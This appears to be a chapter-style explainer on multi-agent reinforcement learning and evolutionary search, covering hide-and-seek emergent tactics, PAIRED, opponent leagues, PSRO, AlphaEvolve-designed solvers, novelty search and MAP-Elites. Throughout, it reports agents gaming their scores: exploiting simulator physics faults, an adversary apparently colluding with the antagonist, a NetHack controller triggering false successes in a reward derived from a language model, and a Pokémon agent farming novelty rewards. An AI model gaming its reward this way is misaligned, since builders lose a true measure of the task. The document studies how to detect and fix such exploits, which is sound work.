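| Games so far | What changed |
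|---|---|
| Start | Hiders ran away and seekers chased them |
| About 25 million | Hiders built shelters from boxes and locked them |
| About 100 million | Seekers used ramps to jump into the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders dragged the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there |
| About 380 million | Seekers rode on boxes into the shelters |
| Later | Hiders locked all the boxes before building |

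Baker and colleagues thought that locking the ramps would be the last stage, since it seemed to take away the seekers' only tool. Quanta Magazine reports that the team had predicted the chasing and the forts but not the box riding.

The seekers' trick, which the researchers call box surfing, works because an agent in the simulation moves by applying a force to itself, whether or not it is standing on the ground. A seeker drags a box next to a locked ramp, climbs the ramp and steps onto the box. It then grabs the box and moves, and the box moves with it. Once it reaches the shelter, it jumps in.

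Baker and colleagues list surfing among the small inaccuracies that their agents exploited, but they kept the movement rule and let the hiders respond. Of the six stages in their headline result, one therefore exploits a simulator fault and another defends against it, so only four are about hide-and-seek as the builders imagined it.

A fault stays in the simulation even if opponents learn to counter it. The hiders' score kept falling after they learned to lock the boxes, and the researchers think teams of one or two often ran out of time. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. So in the final game, the hiders spend a good part of their effort protecting themselves from a physics error.

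The researchers did have to fix another exploit. In early versions, the play area had no boundary, and hiders learned to use their head start to grab a box and run away indefinitely, holding it between themselves and the seekers. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders always won this way, while Packt Hub, repeating the researchers' own captions, says they learned it only in rare cases. Both could be true if few search runs found the trick but it always worked once found. The researchers added walls and a 10-point penalty for going too far outside an 18-metre square, which is as much as a hider can earn in ten steps of successful hiding.

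A similar strategy appeared when Baker and colleagues simplified the arena. In two of the three variants with a single hider and no walls, hiders ran off with boxes, using them as moving shields, and the teams never got past two stages. The researchers attributed this to less variety in the training games. The easy trick may also have left little to gain from learning a harder one.

The hiders also found that they could get rid of a ramp by pushing it into a corner of the play area at the right angle, which forced it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to errors in how the physics engine handles contact between objects. Walls that objects can't pass through would fix it directly. A penalty for removing objects would at least discourage it. Baker and colleagues used one in a simplified version of the game, where agents lose points for taking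 an object outside the play area.

Some surprises in this project involved no fault in the physics. In a variant of the game, seekers collected food and hiders had to protect it. Baker and colleagues hoped that the hiders would build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase to push the motionless seekers into a corner and trap them there behind long boxes. The researchers had added a penalty to keep hiders away from the outer walls, but it applied only after the preparation phase. The strategy broke no rules and protected the food extremely well. Whether to forbid it depends on whether the builder wants to see forts or only wants the food protected.

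### A score that depends on two agents

In multi-agent training, one controller's score can depend on how another performs, and this can create loopholes that neither controller could use alone. PAIRED is a method for training a controller to cope with a wide range of environments, which Dennis and colleagues introduced in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). It trains three controllers together. The protagonist is the one the researchers want to improve, the antagonist attempts the same tasks, and the adversary designs the tasks. The score is

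antagonist's reward − protagonist's reward

The adversary and the antagonist both receive this number, and the protagonist receives its negative.

If the adversary earned points whenever the protagonist failed, it could just build impossible mazes. The subtraction prevents this. Suppose solving a maze is worth 1. In an impossible maze, both solvers get 0, so the adversary gets 0 − 0 = 0. In a very easy maze, both solvers get 1, so the adversary gets 1 − 1 = 0. It gets 1 only for a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't, so the protagonist keeps meeting mazes that are hard but possible.

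The PAIRED protagonist solved Labyrinth, a difficult test maze that none of the controllers had seen in training, in 40% of trials. A controller whose adversary simply minimised its reward succeeded in 10% of trials, and one trained on random mazes succeeded in 0%.

According to Dharna and colleagues, PAIRED training failed on a robot control task in which the adversary changed the resistance of the robot's joints while the robot was moving. The adversary appeared to tell the two robots apart, and it applied noticeably stronger forces to the protagonist while making things easier for the antagonist. Suppose fair treatment would have produced rewards of 90 for the antagonist and 60 for the protagonist. The adversary and the antagonist would each get the difference, 30. If the adversary instead helps the antagonist to 95 and holds the protagonist down to 10, the adversary and the antagonist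 each get 85, although neither robot has become any better at the task.

Dharna and colleagues call this collusion, but the researchers did not establish how the adversary identified the robots. The protagonist and the antagonist may have begun to move differently, which let the adversary infer from a robot's position which one it was facing. The antagonist might even have learned to return to positions that the adversary could recognise. It is also unclear how common the problem is, because Dennis and colleagues report a successful experiment in which the adversary applied forces to the joints of a simulated hopping robot.

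A researcher could test the explanation fairly directly by recording the forces applied to the antagonist and then applying exactly those forces to the protagonist. Both robots would then face the same challenge, as the two solvers do in the maze experiments, where the adversary finishes each maze before either solver enters it. If the gap in rewards shrank, unequal treatment would account for at least some of it. To check whether the adversary was recognising the robots from their positions, the researcher could hide the positions from it and train again.

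### How to sort a surprising result

When a search returns an unexpectedly high score, the controller may have a good strategy, the score may reward the wrong thing, or the simulation may have a fault. For example, when a robot in the simulated warehouse drives through closed gates, the builder at first knows only that it delivers goods much faster than any other robot.

The first step is to watch replays. Replays alone showed Foerster's team that their units were leaving the battlefield, although the scores had looked good. Scores are an especially poor guide in games where one side's gain is the other's loss, because, as Baker and colleagues point out, it can be unclear whether both teams are improving or neither is. They therefore tracked how far boxes and ramps moved and how many were locked. In the warehouse, the replays show the robot speeding up before each closed gate and appearing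 on the other side.

The builder then needs to find the event that earns the score. It helps to log points at every time step, with a separate total for each kind of reward. In the shield case, this log would show points for damage continuing long after the enemy should have been dead. In the warehouse, the points come from ordinary deliveries, so the score is fine, and the unusual part is the short route through the gates.

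A builder who suspects a problem with the score can often apply a different score to the recorded games without changing the simulation. For example, counting wins in the StarCraft recordings would show how often the controllers with the most damage points won.

When the builder suspects a simulator fault, they should change only one mechanism. Say the robot is 0.6 metres long, the gate is 0.2 metres thick, and the simulator checks for collisions every quarter of a second. At 4 metres per second, the robot travels 1 metre between checks, so it can be entirely in front of the gate at one check and past it at the next. If the simulator checks every twentieth of a second, the robot travels only 0.2 metres between checks, so at least one check will find it overlapping the gate.

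Next, the builder runs the old controller in the changed simulator without further training. Further training could replace the old trick with a new one, and the score might never drop. The builder also runs the same test on a few ordinary controllers. If their scores collapse too, the change has broken more than the suspected trick. The builder repeats each test several times because scores vary by chance.

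Only then does the builder search again from scratch. The two results together suggest an explanation:

| Old controller after the change | New search after the change | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Scores as well as before | Skip this for now | The suspected mechanism wasn't the cause |
| Scores much worse | Finds the same tactic without the fault | The tactic is sound, and the old controller carried it out in a way that relied on the fault |
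| Scores much worse | Finds ordinary strategies with lower scores | The earlier advantage came from the fault |
| Scores much worse | Finds another strange route to a high score | There is probably a second fault, so the builder starts again |

None of these interpretations is certain. A new search might miss a sound tactic by chance, and a neural network can fail after a small change simply because its training didn't include the new conditions.

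Changing a single mechanism isn't always possible. Ha and Schmidhuber, whose work Dharna and colleagues describe, trained a neural network to imitate a game based on Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. They then trained a controller entirely inside the imitation. In some early experiments, the controller learned to move in a way that stopped the monsters from firing and put out fireballs that had started to form, which isn't possible in the real game. The imitation has no line of code for fireballs that a researcher could edit, so the practical test is whether the trick still works in the original game.

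### When the fault is the useful find

A software tester who is looking for faults has good reason to use the strongest search available.

In the dungeon game NetHack, for example, Klissarov and colleagues trained a controller to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down, using a score partly derived from a language model's judgement of what looks like progress. Its recorded success rate was 40%, which was unprecedented. But Dharna and colleagues recount that the controller stayed on the first level, where it killed a monster called a yellow mold and ate it, which made the player character hallucinate. Hallucinating players see every monster change shape at random, and the program recorded a success whenever a monster next to the player looked like the Oracle.

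Earlier algorithms hadn't found this fault in the same environment. Klissarov and colleagues think their method explored the game more thoroughly and so reached rarer situations. A weak search's failure to find faults is therefore poor evidence that a program has none.

A search for high scores also misses many faults, because it keeps only those that help a controller score. In hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to push ramps through walls because losing the ramps hurt the seekers. A fault that made hiders easier to see would not have helped them, though the seekers might have found it. Searching on both sides therefore covers more faults than searching on one, but it still misses faults that help neither side.

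A tester can find those by changing the score to reward controllers for making the program break rules it should always follow. In hide-and-seek, a controller might earn points whenever an object ends up outside the walls or two solid objects overlap. The tester could also shape this score by giving more points the further one object sinks into another. The resulting controllers would be bad at hide-and-seek, but each would come with a recorded sequence of actions that triggers a particular fault. Programmers can replay that sequence after every code change to check that the fault hasn't come back.

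Finally, the tester has to check whether the fault is in the simulator or in the system it models. The warehouse robot that drives through gates exploits an error in the simulator, and real gates would stop it. But parking a robot across an aisle would also turn away the rival firm's real robots if they run the same ten-second rule, and the firm would want to know about that.

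## Choosing the opponents a controller is scored against

The robot that parks across the aisle gains time when its rivals steer around anything that has stood still for ten seconds. If they waited a minute instead, it would lose more time than it gained. The choice of opponents therefore largely determines which strategies the search can find.

### From one opponent to a league

The simplest choice is one fixed opponent. The search then looks for the controller that scores highest against that opponent, called a best response, and tends to find whatever the opponent does badly. That is how Masek and colleagues' aircraft learned to wait for Shaw to turn away. A single opponent suits a tester who wants to find the weaknesses of one system, but the winning controller may be useless against other opponents.

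Scoring a controller against a fixed pool of opponents makes narrow tricks less useful. In Axelrod's pool of eight, a rule that did well against only one opponent would have had a poor average score. But a pool contains only strategies that somebody has already written, and once a controller beats them all, the scoring no longer pushes it to improve. In *Competition, Coevolution and the Game of Tag*, Reynolds points out the paradox that a builder would need an expert controller to use as an opponent before evolving one.

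Reynolds instead evolved tag players purely through competition with each other. This is coevolution, a search in which the opponents evolve too. They can get harder to beat as the controller improves, and there is no fixed expert to overfit. The builder still has to decide who plays whom. In a population of 50, playing everyone against everyone takes 1,225 matches. A knockout tournament takes only 49, but a good controller may lose early to the one opponent it can't beat.

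Self-play trains a controller against current or past versions of itself. These opponents are usually about the right strength, but the controller may never face a style of play it didn't develop itself. Researchers have beaten superhuman Go programs with strategies that self-play had not prepared the programs for.

A controller scored against an archive of past winners has to keep beating old opponents as well as new ones. This preserves old skills, but it requires many matches against opponents that are no longer a challenge.

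A league also trains some agents to find weaknesses in others. In the league DeepMind used for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar, the main agents trained against the whole league, while agents called exploiters trained only to beat the current main agents. When an exploiter found a weakness, the main agents faced that exploiter in training and could learn to fix the weakness. A league can therefore find both broad strategies and narrow tricks, but each exploiter needs its own training and can still miss weaknesses.

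### Winning every match and getting nowhere

Rock-paper-scissors is a good test case because every move beats one move and loses to another. Count a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose the search always finds the best response to its latest opponent, and the winner then becomes the next opponent:

| Generation | Opponent | Controller found | Score against this opponent | Average against all three moves |
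|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Paper | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Paper | Scissors | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Scissors | Rock | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Rock | Paper | 1 | 0 |

Each new player beats the previous one, yet after three generations the search is back at its starting strategy. This is called cycling, in which a search keeps returning to the same or similar strategies in the same or similar order. Cycling involves forgetting, which means losing the ability to beat earlier opponents. For example, the scissors player in generation 2 loses to rock, which the paper player in generation 1 could beat.

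Coevolution can also stop producing useful competition when one side gets so far ahead that the results no longer separate better candidates from worse ones on the other side. *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) calls this disengagement. If ten beginners each play a chess grandmaster, they all score zero, even if some are much better than others, so selection among them is random.

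Cartlidge and Bullock coevolved two populations of 20 rock-paper-scissors players for 256 generations. Each player had three numbers that set its chances of choosing each move. Players could evolve to choose all three moves equally often, a strategy no opponent can beat on average, but the populations did not settle on it. When one population favoured paper, the other moved to scissors, so the first moved to rock, and so on. A full cycle took about 40 generations. As a population adapted to rock players, its score against them rose, but it became easier for scissors players to beat.

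The cycles became irregular when Cartlidge and Bullock used finite state machines. Mutations tended to change a machine's play drastically or not at all, so a population often had to wait for a useful mutation. At generation 48 of one run, every player on one side chose scissors and every player on the other chose rock. The losing side then switched to rock, which turned its losses into draws.

Flat scores can also be misleading, because controllers may keep changing after their scores level off. In *Intelligence Arms Race*, Osawa (2014) evolved populations of 50 finite state machines in a version of the prisoner's dilemma where two players do best by taking turns to defect. Mutual cooperation earns each player 1 point per round, while taking turns earns each player 7 and −3 alternately, an average of 2. In 43 of 100 search runs, scores levelled off near 2 within the first 300 generations,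 but the machines kept growing until the runs ended at generation 1,500. By then they had an average of 378 transitions, about 27 of them in use. Osawa cautions that a larger machine isn't necessarily more intelligent, so this growth isn't necessarily progress.

In 56 of the other runs, the population got stuck at about 1 point. Nearly all the machines in those runs used a strategy identical or close to a simple one that defects forever once the opponent has defected. A newcomer that tried to take turns would have set off this punishment with its first defection.

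### Matches against ancestors

A simulation can save old controllers, so researchers can arrange matches across generations. Cliff and Miller, who evolved neural networks for pursuit and evasion in the 1990s, introduced a test of current individuals against ancestral opponents. After the search, the researcher plays the best pursuer from each generation against the best evader from that generation and from each earlier one. The researcher then shades one grid cell per pairing according to its score, and repeats the test for the evaders.

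If progress has been steady, pursuers do better against older evaders, and the shading changes gradually across the grid. Regular cycling produces diagonal stripes. For example, generation 4's paper player in the table above scores 1 against its current opponent, and −1, 0 and 1 against the opponents from one, two and three generations earlier.

Real grids are harder to read. Of the 22 that Cartlidge and Bullock found in the literature, eight showed progress, four were largely uniform, ten had an irregular tartan pattern, and none had regular stripes. Some researchers, including Nolfi and Floreano, had taken the tartan pattern as support for cycling. Cartlidge and Bullock's irregular cycles did produce this pattern, but so did random drift, in a run where they gave every player the same chance of offspring regardless of its score.

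To tell cycling from random drift, they recorded what the best players did. In the cycling run, whenever one side's best player mostly chose rock, the other side's best player went on to choose paper. Random drift produced no such sequence. This check works well for a game with three moves, but for aircraft or robots, somebody would first have to decide which behaviours to record.

Ancestral tests also leave out later opponents. Nolfi and Floreano's master tournament includes them by playing the best controller from each generation against the best opponents from every generation. If predators from generation 200 do better than predators from generation 100 against prey from generation 500, the generation-200 predators have probably learned something more general than how to beat the prey they evolved against.

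*Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) distinguishes local progress (improvement against current opponents), historical progress (improvement against earlier opponents), and global progress (improvement against all possible opponents). Nobody can test global progress completely. A master tournament gives some indication of it, and opponents from separate search runs give a better one because they did not evolve alongside the controllers being tested.

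### Sharing credit and keeping old champions

Rosin and Belew proposed two remedies in the 1990s. Their competitive fitness sharing gives more credit for beating opponents that few others can beat. Each opponent is worth one point, and all the candidates that beat it split the point equally. A candidate's fitness is therefore

the sum, over the opponents it beats, of 1 / (number of candidates that beat that opponent)

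Suppose nine candidates always play paper and one always plays scissors. They face three rock players and one paper player. Each paper candidate wins three matches and the scissors candidate wins only one, so counting wins would favour paper. With shared credit, the candidates that beat an opponent split one point between them. Each paper candidate then gets 3 × 1/9 = 0.33 points, while the scissors candidate gets a full point for being the only one to beat the paper player. The search therefore keeps a rare ability that might be useful later. But sharing credit doesn't help when no candidate can beat any opponent, because every score is still zero.

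Their second remedy, the hall of fame, saves a copy of the best controller on each side after each generation. The search then scores new candidates against opponents drawn at random from these saved controllers. A candidate that can no longer beat old champions loses points. The older champions can also distinguish between weak candidates when current opponents are too strong for all of them.

Nolfi and Pagliuca compared the hall of fame with three other methods in a chase between simulated wheeled robots. Predators scored more for catching the prey sooner, and prey scored more for lasting longer. The researchers did ten search runs with each method and allowed 75 billion simulation steps per run. They then took the best predator and the best prey from each run and played all 40 predators against all 40 prey:

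| Method | Opponents during the search | Predators' average score | Prey's average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | Random draws from all past champions | 0.282 | 0.511 |
| Maxsolve* | Random draws from up to 25,000 champions, after removing weaker ones | 0.335 | 0.552 |
| Archive* | Random draws from an archive shared by ten populations | 0.415 | 0.613 |
| Generalist | Ten strong opponents at a time, with regular tests against all 80 | 0.572 | 0.720 |

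The Generalist method keeps 80 controllers on each side and no archive. It copies ten of them and trains the copies for 20 generations against ten opponents. It then tests the copies against all 80 opponents, and a copy replaces one of the worst controllers only if the copy performs better. This test rejects changes that help only against the ten training opponents.

In master tournaments, all four methods made progress overall, but only the Generalist method improved consistently from one phase of the search to the next. Its advantage over the other three was statistically significant for both predators and prey. Part of that advantage may come from variety, since the Generalist method had 80 parents on each side while Archive and Maxsolve* had one. Running the hall of fame with 80 populations would help show how much. The comparison covers only one task, and Nolfi helped develop the winning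 method.

A controller with a strong average score can still have a serious weakness. One of the Generalist predators was effective against most prey, but a prey robot that moved back and forth made it spin harmlessly on the spot.

### Measuring the worst case

Exploitability measures this kind of weakness as how much more a best-responding opponent gets against a strategy than it would get at equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody can gain by switching alone. In rock-paper-scissors, both players at equilibrium choose each move a third of the time and average zero.

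If a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, an opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter, averaging 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. Always playing rock would average 0 and always playing scissors −0.25, so paper is the best response. The player's exploitability is 0.25 − 0 = 0.25. Exploitability is 1 for a player who always chooses rock and 0 for one who chooses each move equally often.

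Every strategy averages zero against all three moves, so that average can't distinguish these players. Each controller in the cycling example had an exploitability of 1, so measuring exploitability would have shown immediately that they weren't improving.

Low exploitability doesn't guarantee a high score against a particular opponent, however. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who mixes the moves equally only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock, while a player who always plays paper wins every round. Exploitability therefore matters more when the controller will face unknown opponents than when the builder knows who they will be.

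In small games, a program can calculate a strategy's exploitability exactly by working through every possible course of play. In a large simulation, researchers have to search for the best response, and they will underestimate the exploitability if they fail to find it.

### Growing a pool and solving the game

Policy-space response oracles, or PSRO, combine an archive with a calculation of how to use it. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the method. It goes like this:

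1. Start with a small pool of controllers for each player.
2. Play the controllers against each other and put their average scores in a table.
3. Treat the table as a game in which each player picks a controller, and calculate how often each player should pick each one.
4. Train a new controller for each player against opponents drawn in those proportions.
5. Add the new controllers to the pools and go back to step 2.

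The "oracle" is step 4, which supplies an approximate best response, usually by reinforcement learning. Step 3 can use various rules. If it finds an equilibrium of the table and step 4 finds exact best responses, rock-paper-scissors takes three rounds:

| Pool | Equilibrium of the pool | Best response | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
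| Rock, paper, scissors | Each a third of the time | None gains anything | 0 |

The cycling search found the same three moves in the same order as PSRO. PSRO reaches equilibrium because it keeps all three and computes how often to play each.

The proportions in step 3 make a big difference. If all the weight goes on the latest opponent, PSRO becomes the search that cycles. If every member of the pool gets equal weight, as in a hall of fame with random draws, progress can be slow. For example, when the pool holds one rock player and one paper player, the best response is paper again, which beats rock and draws with paper. Scissors only equals paper's score once the pool contains two paper players.

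Rock-paper-scissors is a worst case for pool size because the pool must contain every strategy before the mixture is safe, which would be infeasible in a large game. Lanctot and colleagues cite evidence that in many games, especially long ones, an equilibrium needs a smaller share of the strategies.

"A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning" shows why mixtures are useful by testing controllers that had trained together in laser tag, where players score by hitting each other twice with a light beam. The training was repeated from different random starts, and players from different runs were then paired. On one small map, players who had trained together earned 30.4 points between them, but players from different runs earned 20.0, a loss of 34%. On a map where players could see less of the action, the loss was 72%. The controllers had overfitted to their training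 partners, even though the partners were learning too.

A faster approximation of PSRO, which trains several levels of controllers in parallel, cut these losses to 5.5% and 15%. On the first map, the combined score fell slightly, to 28.2, for players who had trained together and rose to 26.6 for players from different runs. Ordinary training had caused almost no loss in an apple-collecting game, where the players hardly need to react to each other.

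In a simplified form of poker, PSRO and its faster version exploited fixed opponents better than an established method called neural fictitious self-play, but the older method eventually became less exploitable. Lanctot and colleagues suggest that it was better at mixing individual actions deep in the game, whereas PSRO mixes whole controllers.

PSRO also needs a lot of computation. With 20 controllers per player, the table has 400 entries for two players and 8,000 for three, and each entry may take many simulated games to estimate. Each new controller must also be trained separately. Researchers are still trying to reduce this computation, for example in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026).

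### Using AlphaEvolve to redesign the solver

People have usually designed the rule for step 3 by hand. In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026) searched for a better one with AlphaEvolve, a code-rewriting system built on a language model. They searched over learning algorithms rather than controllers, and each candidate was code for choosing the proportions during training and in the final mixture. The system scored each candidate by running PSRO with that code on four small card and dice games and measuring the exploitability of the resulting strategies.

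The researchers then tested the winning algorithm on those four games and 14 others. It ranked in the top three on all 18 when compared with human-designed rules. But it was complicated, and removing parts of it made little difference on the 14 new games or even helped slightly. Li and colleagues wrote a simpler version around the parts that seemed to matter. On the new games, its exploitability was about 13% lower, on an average that excludes the most extreme results.

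They found clearer overfitting in a second search, which redesigned counterfactual regret minimisation. This method plays a game repeatedly and shifts towards the actions that would have done better in the past. A simplified version of AlphaEvolve's algorithm was about six times as exploitable as the original on the training games, but about a quarter less exploitable on the new ones. So an algorithm can overfit to its training games much as a controller overfits to its opponents.

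Li and colleagues report only one AlphaEvolve run, so we don't know whether another run would find similar algorithms. They also used games small enough to calculate exact best responses. An aircraft or warehouse simulation would need reinforcement learning to approximate best responses, and the new rules might lose their advantage when the approximations are poor.

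## Searching for different behaviours as well as high scores

A clever strategy earns a high score against the right opponents, but the search has to reach it through earlier versions that may score badly. Suppose the warehouse robot loses one second for every second it stays parked across the aisle. Its rivals leave only after 25 seconds, and the empty aisle then saves it 40 seconds.

| Time parked | Time gained overall |
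|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 |
| 5 seconds | −5 |
| 15 seconds | −15 |
| 25 seconds | +15 |

If a search starts from a robot that never stops and changes the stopping time by a few seconds at a time, longer stops will score worse and the search will return to zero. Researchers call a score like this deceptive, although no agent is misleading another. Osawa's populations got stuck for a similar reason, since the first player to try taking turns set off a punishment.

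Cowan (2021) points out in *Strategies for Evolving Diverse and Effective Behaviours in Pursuit Domains* that evolution tends to exploit the same behaviours even in separate runs, so running the search again may not find new ones. For example, a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man that evolved to minimise its distance from the player would chase the player in a straight line every time. Cowan's experiments evolved a predator to hunt 20 hand-written prey, and rewarded it for catching prey and for behaving differently from other predators. One way of combining the two rewards produced varied and effective predators.

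To reward controllers for behaving differently, a program has to measure how their behaviour differs. It uses a behaviour descriptor, a short list of numbers that summarises what a controller did.

### Novelty search

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley proposed, ignores the score and selects controllers for unusual behaviour. *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities* (Brown, Turner and colleagues, 2016) describes the steps. The program starts with random controllers, runs each one in the simulation and calculates descriptors of its behaviour. It compares these descriptors with those of the behaviours seen so far, adds some or all of the new behaviours to an archive, and breeds the next generation mainly from the most novel controllers. It then repeats the process with the new generation.

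The novelty of a behaviour b is its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the archive and the current population:

novelty(b) = (1/k) × [d(b, β₁) + d(b, β₂) + … + d(b, βₖ)]

Here β₁ to βₖ are those k nearest neighbours, and d is the distance between two sets of descriptors.

Suppose the warehouse robots have warning lights, and the builder chooses two descriptors. The first is the average distance a robot keeps from other robots, as a fraction of 10 metres, and the second is the share of time its light is on. A new controller scores 0.6 on the first and 0.5 on the second. The archive holds four earlier behaviours:

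| Archived behaviour | Distance kept | Time signalling | Distance from the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| D | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The distance to A is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. With k = 3, the nearest neighbours are C, B and A, so the novelty is (0.3 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.4. The program then adds the new behaviour to the archive. If another controller later does exactly the same thing, its three nearest neighbours are at distances 0, 0.3 and 0.4. Its novelty is only 0.23, so the search has to keep finding new behaviours to maintain high novelty.

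Selection for novelty doesn't depend on how many goods the robot delivers. A robot that parks for 15 seconds can survive because no earlier robot did that, and one of its offspring may park for 25 seconds. Brown and colleagues report Lehman and Stanley's finding that selecting for novelty often solves the original task faster than selecting for high scores.

### MAP-Elites

Novelty search can fill its archive with controllers that are unusual and useless. Quality-diversity search keeps the best controller found for each kind of behaviour, so a controller competes only with others that behave like it. The best-known version is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015:

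1. Choose the descriptors and divide each into ranges, which makes a grid of cells.
2. Run some random controllers and put each in the cell that matches its behaviour.
3. Pick a controller from the grid at random, copy it and mutate the copy.
4. Run the copy and record its score and descriptors.
5. If its cell is empty, keep it. If its cell is occupied, keep whichever of the two scores higher. Then go back to step 3.

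In the warehouse, say the builder divides distance at 5 metres and signalling at one third and two thirds of the time, which makes six cells. Robots have to drive slowly while their warning lights are on, and other robots move out of the way of a flashing light. The first five controllers do this:

| Controller | Distance kept | Time signalling | Deliveries per hour | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
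| 1 | 6 m | 5% | 30 | Enters an empty cell |
| 2 | 7 m | 10% | 34 | Replaces controller 1 |
| 3 | 6 m | 80% | 12 | Enters an empty cell |
| 4 | 8 m | 5% | 31 | Loses to controller 2 |
| 5, a mutated copy of 3 | 2 m | 75% | 41 | Enters an empty cell |

Controller 3 flashes its light too far from its rivals for any of them to move aside, so the flashing only slows it down. A search that kept only the highest scorer would have discarded it. MAP-Elites keeps it because no other controller signals that much from that distance, but discards controller 4, even though controller 4 makes more than twice as many deliveries. Controller 5 inherits the flashing light but drives close to its rivals, who clear a path for it. To go directly from controller 2 to controller 5, a search would have had to change both the signalling and the distance at once.

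The finished grid also shows how well each kind of behaviour can do, which a single winning controller can't. But each added descriptor multiplies the number of cells. With ten ranges per descriptor, two descriptors make 100 cells and five make 100,000.

In a multi-agent simulation, the builder also has to keep the opponents the same or run the stored controllers again when the opponents change. Otherwise a controller could hold its cell because it scored well against opponents that were easier to beat.

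### Thirty robots with one sensor

Brown and colleagues used novelty search, with no task in mind, to find out what a swarm of very simple robots could do. Each simulated robot had two wheels and one sensor, which detected only whether another robot was straight ahead. The robots had no memory, and all 30 used the same controller, a neural network with four weights. The network set one pair of wheel speeds for when the sensor was on and another for when it was off.

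The researchers chose five descriptors:

- the robots' average speed
- how far they were from the swarm's centre
- how much those distances varied
- the swarm's angular momentum
- its rotation regardless of distance from the centre

The search ran for 100 generations of 100 controllers, using the 15 nearest neighbours to measure novelty. The final archive held 8,020 entries rather than 10,000 because the most novel controllers carried over from one generation to the next.

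The archive held 8,020 swarms, too many to watch, so a clustering program sorted them into between two and ten groups and picked a representative of each. The researchers watched the representatives and identified five collective behaviours. Two of these, forming an evenly spaced rotating circle and gathering into a cluster, were already known to be possible for such robots. The other three were new for robots this simple. The swarm spread out, followed the walls, or milled as ants and fish do, circling a common centre without forming a neat ring.

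The behaviours the researchers saw depended on the clustering method as well as the search. A second clustering method, applied to the same archive, returned many variations on the rotating circle and missed milling.

### Teams and opponents

Variety can also help when several controllers evolve together. *Novelty Driven Cooperative Coevolution* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2017) studied searches in which each team member comes from its own population and each controller receives the whole team's score. Such searches tend to settle early on stable but mediocre combinations.

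Suppose two robots must push a box together, and they score 5 if both push left, 10 if both push right, and 0 if they disagree. Once both populations push left, a robot that tries pushing right reduces its team's score to 0 and has no offspring. If the search rewards new team behaviour, that robot can survive for a while, which gives the other population time to produce a partner that also pushes right. Gomes and colleagues tested novelty search in three simulated multi-robot tasks and found that it could avoid this attraction to stable combinations.

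Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) note in *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution* that competing populations also often converge early on certain kinds of behaviour instead of continuing an arms race. They propose three ways of adding novelty search. Novelty is harder to measure here because a controller's behaviour depends on its opponent. A pursuer that always drives straight ahead may look new just because the evader did something unusual.

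### Rainbow goop

A score that rewards complicated behaviour doesn't necessarily produce variety. In *Amorphous Fortress*, Charity, Rajesh and colleagues (2023) evolved small worlds of agents displayed as keyboard characters. Each of the 15 kinds of agent had its own finite state machine. The possible states were nine actions, including moving, chasing another kind of agent, copying itself and turning into another kind. Transitions depended on conditions such as standing next to a particular character.

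The researchers wanted large machines that used most of their parts, so they scored each world by

v / (u + 1) × t

where t is the total number of states and transitions in all the machines, v is how many of them the agents used, and u is how many they didn't. If a world has 100 parts and uses 60, it scores 60/41 × 100, or about 146. If it uses 80, it scores about 381.

The search used a hill climber, which mutates one world at a time and keeps the new version only if it scores higher. Five runs of 1,000 generations, with 20 time steps per simulation, reached an average score of 345. On average, the agents in the final worlds used 72% of their states and 58% of their transitions.

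The best worlds also looked alike. Agents copied themselves until the world was almost too full to continue, and then turned into other kinds of agent, a pattern the researchers named "rainbow goop". This worked because a part counted as used if any agent of that kind had used it, so making more copies gave each part more chances to be used.

Charity and colleagues suggest novelty search or MAP-Elites as a next step. MAP-Elites could, for instance, use the number of living agents as a descriptor. The archive would then keep a sparse world where a few agents chase each other, no matter how high the goop scored.

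### When the descriptors measure the wrong difference

The weakness of all these methods is that they favour any difference the descriptors measure. Dharna and colleagues give an example from the video game Pokémon Red, where the programmer Peter Whidden wanted a learning agent to explore the map. His program stored shrunken screenshots and rewarded the agent whenever the current screen differed enough from all of them.

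At first this worked, and the agent soon left the starting room. But it then stopped in a part of the first town with animated water, flowers and people walking about. Their movements kept producing new screens, so the agent could collect rewards without going anywhere. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent then explored the rest of the map.

This repair was easy because the animations changed the screen less than a new place did. Dharna and colleagues suggest that describing the objects on the screen instead of comparing pixels would also have prevented this problem, but that the agent might then find a way to keep changing the objects.

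Irrelevant descriptors can waste effort even if nothing in the simulation is random. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, found that evolution first explores whichever descriptors are easiest to vary. If those have little to do with the task, the search spends much of its time on useless behaviour and may never find a high-scoring controller. One of their remedies is to rank controllers by a weighted sum of novelty and score, though too much weight on score can make the search get stuck, as score-only search did.

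### Hand-chosen, learned and human-judged descriptors

A neural network can learn descriptors from images of the swarm, so researchers don't have to choose them by hand. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, trained such a network partly on people's judgements of which behaviours looked alike. Novelty search with the learned descriptors, followed by clustering, did better than picking a few controllers at random.

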